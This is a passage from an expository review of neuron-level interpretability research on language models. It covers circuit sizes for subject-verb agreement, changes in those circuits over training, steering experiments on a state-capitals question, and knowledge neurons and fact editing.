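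These controls don't show how broad the shared mechanisms are. Some tasks in a domain are very similar, such as addition in digits and addition in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Scoring neurons just before the answer could also favour those that help produce a type of answer, such as a number, and the similarity checks compared only prompts, not answers. The results are good evidence that the selected neurons aren't equally important for all tasks, but weaker evidence that each domain has its own reasoning mechanism.

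In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared neurons with larger components on six tasks in five smaller models. They measured how much more ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance than ablating the other tasks' circuits. For neurons, the average gap was 29.4 points with an IG method and 26.8 with RelP. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, it was only 0.7 and 5.4 points, even though most of those circuits passed a test of necessity against random components. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation. The one clear failure among the neuron circuits was the circuit for identifying an object's recipient, because ablating it left accuracy on that task unchanged.

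The neuron circuits were much less consistent from one example to the next. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from neurons that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the examples. These shared neurons made up only about 4 per cent of the top 10 per cent for a typical example. Some of this variation is probably unimportant, since the top 10 per cent contains more than 20,000 neurons in these models. But the variation means that a set can be specific to addition and still leave out many of the neurons the model uses for a particular sum.

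## How many neurons subject-verb agreement needs

Subject-verb agreement is the best-studied case of a neuron circuit. Example sentences are easy to generate, and the model has to carry only one piece of information, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. Even so, published counts range from 6 neurons to about 1,500. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as a neuron and how much of the behaviour they wanted the neurons to explain.

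### Four kinds of sentence

The standard benchmark comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who adapted sentences from an earlier study. It has four templates:

| Verb's position | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
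| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

A model that always agreed with the nearest noun would get the third example wrong, because "managers" is plural and "athlete" is singular.

Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 SAE features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later got similar numbers on three of the four templates. Two problems with the comparison weaken it as evidence for abandoning neurons.

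Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including coordinates that aren't direct outputs of a nonlinearity, so most of what they counted were not MLP neurons in the sense used here. Their SAE circuits could also include error terms. Each error term is a whole vector but counts as one unit, which they acknowledge makes a comparison with neurons unfair. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the feature circuits performed much worse.

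### About 200 neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They tried MLP neurons; coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream; and SAE features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. The SAE circuits could again include error terms.

With ten-step IG, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. This is partly because the neurons had more extreme scores, so a few of them accounted for more of the total effect. High-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. SAE features did somewhat better than neurons at this stage.

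Switching from IG to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs trained on MLP outputs. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates, and the scoring took one backward pass instead of ten. RelP helped the SAE features only slightly or not at all, so part of the neurons' earlier disadvantage came from the scoring method. The method mattered less in Pythia-70M, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP was about as good as ten-step IG overall and better for neurons.

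A circuit of neurons and a circuit of learned features may differ even if their counts are similar, because one feature might do the work of several neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests this as a reason circuits of transcoder features can be more compact than neuron circuits. If that's right, the transcoder circuit could be smaller only because each feature does more than a neuron, though it might still be easier to read.

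### Without counterfactual pairs, and in Gemma 2

When Arora and colleagues scored the units without matching counterfactual sentences, MLP neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again beat IG. Both results also held when they tested the circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The test still compared the logits of the two verb forms, so someone using the method this way still has to know which two answers to compare.

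The paired version was also run on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion (2B) and 9 billion parameters. In the 2B model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. In both models, neuron circuits were nearly as small as circuits of SAE features. Using SAEs with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 barely changed circuit size in the 2B model.

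### What the Llama neurons respond to

For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list about 100 of the highest-scoring units in a circuit of 500. Fourteen are at the subject, four are at the preposition and about 80 are at the last noun, where the model predicts the verb. The units at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and tend to respond to whether a noun is plural. Those at the last noun are mostly in late layers and relate more to the form of the verb.

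The highest scorer, L30/N11158, activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The second, L29/N10537, is active just before forms of "be" in several languages. The third, L30/N13476, activates positively at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino", which fits the task because two people joined by "and" take a plural verb. Arora and colleagues knew the task when they read these examples, which would have made it easy to see a connection.

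### How the circuit shrinks during training

Yao and colleagues studied how an agreement circuit develops, whereas the Llama result describes a finished model. They used Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They examined Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m that started from different random seeds.

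The main test sentences have the form "The guard near the doctors". Each pair has one version with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and a model passes only if it gives the right verb a higher probability in both. At step 512 the models always favoured singular verbs, so they passed fewer than 2 per cent of pairs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median Pythia-410m run passed 96.9 per cent and Pythia-1b passed 99.0 per cent. By the end of training these pass rates had fallen slightly, to 91.7 and 94.8 per cent, but the average margin in favour of the right verb had hardly changed.

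At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues used RelP to rank all MLP neurons at the subject position. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that met their 50 per cent threshold for both necessity (tested by ablating the set) and sufficiency (tested by swapping its values).

Testing every circuit size would take too long, so the researchers tested powers of two and interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale. If 16 neurons reached 40 per cent and 32 reached 60 per cent, the estimate for 50 per cent would be 2^4.5, or about 23 neurons. Because the counts are interpolated, small differences between them mean little.

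| Training step | Pythia-1b | Pythia-410m, median of ten runs | Pythia-410m, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 345–766 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 29–349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14–178 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 9–58 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 22 | 6–255 |

Most of the neurons that remained had also mattered earlier in training. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1b's set at step 18,000 were already in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. The decline wasn't steady. Pythia-1b's count doubled between steps 18,000 and 50,000, and two ordinary runs of Pythia-410m also ended with more neurons than they had midway.

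Two other runs had sudden training setbacks, and the neurons in their sets changed almost completely. One of these runs kept its ability to make verbs agree throughout, yet none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final set. Evidently, all the top-ranked neurons for a behaviour can change while the behaviour looks the same.

The counts also depend on the ranking. A better ranking might produce a smaller set that passes the same test, so 555 is an upper limit on the number of neurons Pythia-1b needed at step 2,000.

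### The change of attention heads

The attention heads that carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb also changed during training. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, the score of head 7 in layer 15 (L15 H7) fell from 51 per cent at step 5,000 to 4 per cent by the end of training, while that of L13 H7 rose from 12 to 67 per cent. The highest-scoring head changed in six of the ten Pythia-410m runs, and the top three changed in all ten.

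To find out which attention head a neuron at the subject acts through, the researchers swapped the neuron's value and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding one head's input from the subject's position at its original value. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the neurons they tested in Pythia-1b acted through L15 H7. By the end, L13 H7 was the main remaining route, including for neurons that had previously acted through L15 H7.

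### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit by hand for the final version of Pythia-1b. They started with L13 H7 and 21 neurons, most of them chosen with RelP and a few with another method, then dropped three neurons whose removal made little difference. They say the process involved several judgement calls and that a smaller circuit may exist.

Ten of the remaining 18 neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and detect plurals. One of them, in layer 5, has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. These ten neurons seem to treat the singular as the default. Attention head L13 H7 then carries the information to the last noun, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb.

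Only three of those eight neurons support the right verb. The other five work against it, and replacing them with their average values made the preference for the right verb 24.7 per cent stronger. Yao and colleagues kept these five because they wanted the circuit to represent how the model normally works, even if leaving them out would have improved its scores.

The circuit, made up of 18 neurons and the head L13 H7, has a necessity of 78 per cent and a sufficiency of 83 per cent. Including all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the same layers and positions raises these scores only to 83 and 88 per cent. But the head alone scores 67 and 68 per cent, so the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 points, partly because the subject neurons act through the head and their effects overlap. It would be misleading to say that 18 neurons control agreement without mentioning the head.

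The circuit also covers only one route through the model. It leaves out neurons at the preposition, although by the end of training L13 H7 gets about half as much number information from there as from the subject. It also excludes the first MLP layer at the subject, because ablating that layer damages the model's predictions much more than ablating a later one. Yao and colleagues suspect that this layer computes the number information that the circuit passes on.

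In another test, they left the circuit alone and replaced the other neurons in the same layers and positions with values from random sentences. The average preference for the right verb was 3.48 before the replacement and 3.54 after it, even when the subjects of the random sentences had the opposite number. This is good evidence that the circuit leaves out little that matters within those layers and positions, but it doesn't test the routes that Yao and colleagues had already excluded.

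### New sentence types and Wikipedia text

Yao and colleagues had built the circuit from sentences with prepositional phrases. They tested whether it also works for other sentences, including 80 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Sentence type | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
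| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed above 80 per cent with new subjects and new verbs. The result on WikiText sentences is encouraging, but nearly all of them have a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "The walls of the nave are", so they test new vocabulary more than new grammar.

Adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", caused the main failure. Sufficiency fell to 42 per cent, and on average the swap no longer reversed the model's choice of verb. The eight late neurons may work only when the verb comes right after a noun phrase, in which case the model would need other neurons after an adverb.

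Activations from simple sentences like "The guard" also transferred poorly. Inserting them into the other sentence types gave a sufficiency of 53 to 59 per cent, while activations from longer sentences gave at least 72 per cent. A circuit can matter in all these sentence types even if its activations are not interchangeable between them.

### Which neurons survive a change of scoring method

Yao and colleagues scored neurons by their direct effects, blocking the gradient through the other MLP layers. As a check, they scored the neurons again by their total effects. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

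All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings, so their selection doesn't depend much on which ranking is used. The larger sets from early in training are probably less reliable, because the exact members of a 555-neuron set could depend a lot on how the researchers computed the scores.

The shrinkage itself doesn't seem to come from the scoring. Yao and colleagues measured how much adding 1,024 neurons to the heads increased necessity, and what share of this gain came from the top 16. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the share rose from 12 to 52 per cent with the original scores and from 11 to 55 per cent with the alternative ones.

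Other changes made less difference. Using a counterfactual baseline instead of zero left the top 50 neurons in the same order and kept 944 of the top 1,024. Eight-step IG and RelP had 44 of their top 50 neurons in common. Li and Subramani found much less overlap on six other tasks, where only 16 per cent of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. Their circuits started from the top 10 per cent of neurons on each example, far more than 50, so scoring methods may pick out the same few strongest neurons but differ on the rest.

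### What "enough to control" means

Arora and colleagues write that a circuit of about 10² neurons is "enough to control model behaviour". In their test, this means the model keeps almost all of its preference for the right verb when every MLP neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average. Yao and colleagues test control differently, by changing the chosen units and leaving the rest of the model running.

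| | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia, during training | Pythia-1b, final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | About 200 | 6 to 766 | 18 |
| Positions counted | All | Subject only | Subject and last noun |
| Attention heads | Run normally, not counted | Run normally, not counted | One included |
| Test | Ablate the other neurons, then the circuit | Ablate the circuit, then swap its values | Ablate the circuit, then swap its values |
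| Result | Close to perfect on both | At least 50% on both | 78% and 83% |

The threshold alone could account for a large difference in the number of neurons. In Pythia-1b, 1,024 neurons together with the relevant heads reached a necessity of 98 per cent, but the top 16 neurons provided only about half of what the 1,024 added. Near-perfect scores in Pythia-1b would therefore require many more than 16 neurons, though the published results don't show how many.

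The counts also cover different token positions. About 80 of the 100 or so highest-scoring units that Arora and colleagues list are at the last noun, and the Pythia training counts would leave out all of them. Llama also has 3.5 times as many MLP neurons per token position as Pythia-1b. We therefore can't tell from the figures of 200 and 18 whether Llama uses more neurons for agreement than Pythia does. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on both models, with the same positions and threshold.

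## Testing a neuron set by steering

Subject-verb agreement has only two possible answers, so experiments on it can show little more than whether the model's preference weakened or reversed. Wrong answers to a question like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" can be more informative. The model might answer "Sacramento", which is the capital of another state, or "Texas", which is the state itself. A researcher who knows what a group of neurons does should be able to predict which wrong answer will replace "Austin" when those neurons change. To test this by steering, the researcher rescales the neurons' activations, or adds their output vectors to the residual stream, and checks how the answer changes.

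### Multiplying activations

Arora and colleagues steer a neuron by replacing its activation a with

steered activation = α × a

where α is a multiplier of their choice. The neuron normally adds a × d to the residual stream, so steering changes the stream by (α − 1) × a × d. For a neuron with an activation of 5:

| Multiplier α | Steered activation | Change to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −20 | −25 × d |
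| −1 | −5 | −10 × d |
| 0 | 0 | −5 × d |
| 1 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 10 | +5 × d |
| 4 | 20 | +15 × d |

A multiplier of −4 is therefore a bigger intervention than a multiplier of 4.

The a in the formula is always the activation from the unsteered run, which matters when one neuron in a group affects another. Suppose neurons A and B have activations of 3 and 4, and doubling A alone would raise B to 6. If we steer both with a multiplier of 2, B becomes 8, not 12. Steering overrides A's influence on B, while neurons outside the group respond to the changes as usual. Scaling the neurons' columns of the down projection would be a similar but permanent intervention.

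Zero ablation is the case where α = 0. Larger multipliers can help distinguish a neuron that supports the answer from one whose removal just disrupts the model. If zeroing a neuron makes "Austin" less likely, the neuron may promote "Austin", or later layers may work badly whenever its activation is far from normal. Doubling the activation (α = 2) should make "Austin" more likely in the first case and probably less likely in the second.

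The multiplier needed to change the answer also gives a rough idea of how much the neuron contributes. Suppose "Austin" leads "Texas" by 4 logits, and the neuron contributes s of them. If the effect is linear, then

lead = 4 + (α − 1) × s

If s is 5, the lead disappears at α = 0.2, so removing the neuron (α = 0) changes the answer. (One neuron can contribute more than the whole lead if other neurons contribute towards "Texas".) If s is 1, the lead disappears only at α = −3, when the neuron's effect is reversed and tripled.

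At α = −4, any group that contributes more than 0.8 logits, a fifth of the lead, will change the answer. Large negative multipliers are therefore useful for finding which way a group pushes the answer, even when other neurons contribute most of the lead. But a changed answer at −4 is much weaker evidence that the model depends on the group than a changed answer at 0.

### Adding output vectors

The other method is to add a multiple of a neuron's output vector directly:

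new residual stream = residual stream + c × d

Adding c × d at the output of the neuron's own layer is the same as raising the neuron's activation by c. The main difference from a multiplier is that this also works when the neuron is inactive. Multiplying an activation of 0.01 by 4 gives 0.04, which changes almost nothing, but adding 5 × d has the same effect as raising the activation to 5.01.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a context-gated steering vector. The vector is fixed, and the context determines how much of it the neuron adds. When researchers add the vector themselves, they bypass this gating, so the experiment tests the vector's effect on the rest of the model but not when the neuron would normally be active.

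The vector may also work when added outside its own layer, which would make it more convenient for steering. In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

A neuron can steer an answer strongly without contributing much to it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1, and each unit of activation adds 0.8 logits to the lead of "Austin" over "Texas". If the lead is 4, the neuron contributes 0.08 logits, or 2 per cent of it. Ablation measures this contribution, so ablating the neuron would hardly change the lead. Adding −6 × d would lower the lead by 4.8 logits and make "Texas" the answer, because it simulates an activation much larger in magnitude than the neuron has on this input.

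### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues' main steering experiment uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Dallas question. The prompt includes the start of the model's reply, "Answer:", so the next token should begin the name of the capital. These are the six groups into which they had sorted 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
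| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | Includes an English-specific neuron, a multilingual one and one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | Includes an English-specific neuron, a multilingual one and one for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | All four descriptions include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | Includes a neuron for words ending in "un" |

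The order of the layers fits a two-step calculation. The "Dallas" neurons come first, the "Texas" neurons start just after them, and the "say Austin" neurons are in the last two layers. This mildly supports the grouping, because the names came from the neurons' descriptions and not their positions.

Arora and colleagues then steered each group separately, using one multiplier between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

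A switch to another capital is more informative than a drop in the probability of "Austin". If steering had only damaged the model, we would have no particular reason to expect another capital. The result suggests that the model represents the kind of answer to give and the state the question is about at least partly separately.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the model first works out "Texas" and then uses it to find "Austin". In a model that had learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", suppressing whatever supported "Austin" could also leave another capital as the top answer, because the neurons that promote capitals in general would still be active. A stricter test would set the "Texas" neurons and any "California" neurons to their activations from a question about a city in California, then check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento".

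Steering the "state" group didn't change the answer, possibly because the model doesn't need the word "state" when "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to identify Austin. Other state-related neurons among the 234 that Arora and colleagues left out might also have compensated.

### Steering L23/N8079- on fifty questions

The Texas experiment used one question, but Arora and colleagues also steered a single neuron on all 50 questions in their state-capitals dataset. They chose L23/N8079-, the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, whose automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. They used multipliers from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and for each they measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. For the Dallas question, these are "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas".

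Steering this one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. This presumably happened at the lower multipliers, since the neuron's normal activation supports the capital.

This is better evidence than the group experiment for three reasons. The multipliers range from 0, which removes the neuron, to 2, which doubles its activation, so none reverses the activation's sign. Arora and colleagues tested the same multipliers on every question instead of choosing one for each case. They also picked the neuron from the circuit for the Dallas question, so the other questions test whether it plays the same role in them.

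They consider the neuron evidence that the model maps states to their capitals internally. But the neuron's output vector is the same on every question, so its direct effect can't favour "Austin" for a question about Dallas and "Sacramento" for one about a city in California. It can only promote capitals in general or make state names less likely. Choosing the right capital must depend on something else, such as other neurons or how later layers combine this neuron's output with information about the state.

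The replacement answer is better evidence for the first step, from city to state, than for the second, from state to capital. When the neuron's influence weakens, the model outputs the right state, which doesn't appear in the question, so it must have connected the city with its state by the time it answers. This doesn't prove that the model normally uses the state to find the capital, because it could compute both from the city in parallel.

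### Addition, antonyms and user modelling

Arora and colleagues describe three more case studies. For addition, their evidence comes from attribution scores, not steering. They again measure how often a neuron's score is higher on a random problem with some property than on a random problem without it, so chance is 50 per cent.

For each possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron above 90 per cent. To check that a large search wouldn't produce such results for just any property, they tried the remainder after dividing the sum by each number from 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factors with 10, every result was close to chance. They found one strong neuron for odd and even sums, and one in the last layer for multiples of 5, which makes sense because both properties depend only on the last digit. The neurons for the tens digit had noisier patterns, and may track the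 approximate size of the sum instead.

This makes it unlikely that the last-digit neurons are an accident, but it doesn't show that changing them would change the answer in a predictable way. In the later ADAG experiment, zeroing or doubling a single group of neurons never changed the answer to 18 + 24.

The antonym study used 54 prompts to elicit the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "cold", in each of nine languages. Hundreds of neurons had scores that strongly tracked the language, and tens tracked either the word or the type of contrast, such as temperature. Some of the word neurons were multilingual. For example, the description of L2/N1709- includes German and Spanish words for "cold".

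One neuron in the last layer, L31/N742-, had an average score of 24 per cent on the Hindi prompts and zero on the others. Even so, Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself. They also found no neuron for "opposite" that worked across all the prompts, whereas L23/N8079- is active on every question about capitals.

The third study covers user modelling, or what the model infers about the person it is talking to. Earlier work on circuit tracing hadn't studied this. Arora and colleagues present all three studies as further support for their conclusions from the capitals task.

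### Groups chosen by their descriptions

Steering the model with a group of neurons doesn't show that every neuron in the group matters. L23/N8079- can change most answers by itself, so the other three neurons in "say a capital" might add very little. They are in the group because their descriptions contain the right word. To find out, we would have to steer each one alone, then the group without L23/N8079-.

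Descriptions of learned features may have the same limitation. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. A description of what activates a feature or neuron leaves out those connections.

The names of the Texas groups are also fairly imprecise. Neither of the "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas, and the one that responds to various places in Texas would fit just as well in the "Texas" group. If steering the "Dallas" group changes the answer, the change could equally come from steering the concept of Texas.

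### Multipliers chosen after the fact

A researcher who tries several multipliers and reports only the best one is more likely to find a good match by chance. Suppose we try the eight whole numbers from −4 to 4 other than 1, and each has a 10 per cent chance of producing an answer that happens to fit the group's name. If the trials were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because similar multipliers tend to produce similar answers. Still, the risk of a chance match is a reason to be cautious about the Texas groups, where the multiplier could differ from group to group.

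The choice of multiplier is a concern because a larger one can produce a different effect, not just more of the same one. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. At each of the four strengths, the vector steers towards only one task.

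Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. So the effect of steering a group might not be the sum of its members' effects.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so we can't infer from them how often a neuron's output vector would do the same. He rejects the objection that they are unnatural, arguing that nobody has given a good reason to consider other steering vectors more natural. But a neuron's output vector differs in at least one relevant way. The model itself adds it at many strengths during normal use, so later layers have had a chance to learn to handle that range. This argument doesn't apply to strengths the neuron never reaches.

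Researchers can deal with both problems by choosing a multiplier using some questions and testing it on others, or by reporting the results for every multiplier, as Arora and colleagues did for L23/N8079-.

### Activations the model never produces

Negative multipliers are a particular problem for gated neurons, because a neuron's positive and negative activations can occur in different situations. Shone and Dunlap cite L28/N2760 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which promotes the name "John". Only its negative activations occur with the gate open, so when it is strongly active it always adds a negative multiple of d.

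SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so if the up product is −10, a closed gate can produce a positive activation of at most about 2.8. An open gate with a gate product of 2 gives −17.6 for the same up product. Multiplying this by −1 would set the activation to +17.6, which the neuron may never reach on real text. The result would show how later layers respond to a strong push against "John", but not what any normal activation of the neuron does.

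A large push also rescales everything else in the residual stream, because the model normalises the stream before each layer. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, and steering adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length becomes about 14.1, so after normalisation the original information is 71 per cent as strong as before. The answer could change partly because information about the question is weaker, whatever the added vector represents.

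### Random sets and the base rate

To judge how surprising a changed answer is, we need to know how often steering comparable sets of neurons would also change it. Arora and colleagues don't mention steering random sets in their account of the capitals experiments. The obvious control, applying the same multipliers to 2 to 6 neurons drawn at random from the whole model, would be too easy to pass. If the selected neurons have activations around 5 and the random ones around 0.05, a multiplier of −4 changes each selected neuron's activation by about 25 and each random neuron's by only about 0.25.

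The size of the push should therefore be similar for the random and real groups. An even better control would draw the random groups from the 234 neurons that Arora and colleagues traced but didn't put in any group. Those neurons also have high attribution scores, so they should often affect the answer too. If random groups of them changed "Austin" to another capital as often as the "Texas" group did, we would learn little from the group's name beyond what we already knew from the attribution scores.

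It would help to count separately how often steering a random group of neurons changes the top answer and how often the new answer would fit a given description, as judged by someone who doesn't know which neurons the researcher steered. Attribution already selects neurons that affect the output, so it is the second count that tests whether the descriptions are useful.

For most of ADAG's groups on the Dallas question, zeroing the group barely changed the probability of "Austin". This rough comparison makes the large effect of zeroing "capital city first token" more impressive, but it doesn't show how often a multiplier of −4 would change the answer.

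The Texas groups act as partial controls for one another. Suppressing "Texas" leads to a different capital, whereas suppressing "say a capital" should stop the model from naming a capital at all. General damage to the model wouldn't easily explain this difference. But with only one question and a separately chosen multiplier for each group, we can't tell how often such a pattern would appear by chance.

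### Output vectors compared with trained steering methods

Steering is also a practical way to control a model, but the usual methods need training or labelled examples. In November 2026, Shone (Anthropic Fellows Program) and Dunlap (Anthropic) tested whether neurons' output vectors could do the same job without either.

They worked with open-weight models and chose neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, its automatic description, and a readout of its output vector from a tool called the J-lens. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the selection. Considering a neuron's output as well as what activates it should avoid some of the problems with groups chosen only by the neurons' descriptions.

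Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

How impressive the steering result is depends on which trained methods it is compared with. Hewitt argues that vectors found by gradient descent steer much better than those found by the common alternative, subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another. Matching the second kind of vector would be less impressive.

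The comparison also tests whether neurons can control a behavior, not whether the model normally uses them to produce it. If adding a neuron's output vector makes a model write more politely, the vector is useful for steering even if the neuron is normally inactive when the model is polite. To show that the neuron is part of the mechanism for politeness, researchers would still have to check its activation on polite replies and measure the effect of removing it.

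## Editing a few neurons: stored facts and repetition loops

Unlike steering, an edit changes the model's weights, so it is permanent and applies to every prompt. Researchers have successfully edited facts by changing weights in places where the facts almost certainly weren't stored. So if changing four neurons makes a model less likely to name Dublin as the capital of Ireland, we need other evidence to conclude that those neurons stored the fact.

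### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks rather than continuing a text. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___".

They scored every neuron at the blank with 20-step IG, using a baseline of zero and the probability of the right answer as the metric. They kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. To filter out neurons that might respond to the wording rather than the fact, they used about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept only the neurons shared by most of the prompts. They adjusted the cutoff for "most" until each type of fact had between two and five neurons on average, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the method.

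Across 27,738 facts, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. For comparison, they also chose neurons by the size of their activations alone, and zeroing or doubling those changed the probability by less than 2 per cent.

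They also tried to replace facts by rewriting the neurons' output vectors:

new output vector = old output vector − old answer's embedding + 8 × new answer's embedding

The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

The edit's success is weaker evidence of storage than the zeroing test, because the edit writes the new answer into the neuron and so could work at any neuron that is active enough on the prompt, whatever that neuron did before. As with steering, random neurons are a weak baseline, because they are probably much less active.

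### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same search on sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where BERT has to choose between words like "that" and "those". The search found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those".

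Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including some that weren't part of the search. It had the same effect on "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Editing these neurons rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent. For facts, the paper cites an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

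They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This is partly a disagreement about what to call knowledge. Finding grammar neurons doesn't show that the fact neurons were misidentified, since a model could use MLP neurons for both. The low success rates are a stronger objection. If four neurons held a whole fact, zeroing them should usually remove the answer, not just lower its probability by 29 per cent. The neurons may well help recall the fact, but much of the recall must happen elsewhere. This fits the view in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) that knowledge is typically spread over many layers.

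Other editing methods succeed far more often. In Niu and colleagues' tests, ROME, which changes the down projection of one MLP layer, worked on 96 to 100 per cent of the prompts it targeted. But an edit may not carry over to synonyms. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" and still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

An edit can also override the original fact in some contexts without removing it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined newer methods that score almost perfectly on standard tests. With certain kinds of text added to the prompt, models edited with two of these methods gave the original answer 70 and 73 per cent of the time.

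### Where a fact shows up and where an edit works

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that carry a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers raises the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers carry information about the answer.

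Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether these are also the best layers to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

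One reason for the weak relationship could be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

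They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what many other layers contribute, because the residual stream adds all the contributions together. If so, tracing could correctly show where the information is during a normal run and still not help in choosing a layer to edit, since that choice depends on where a change can alter the output.

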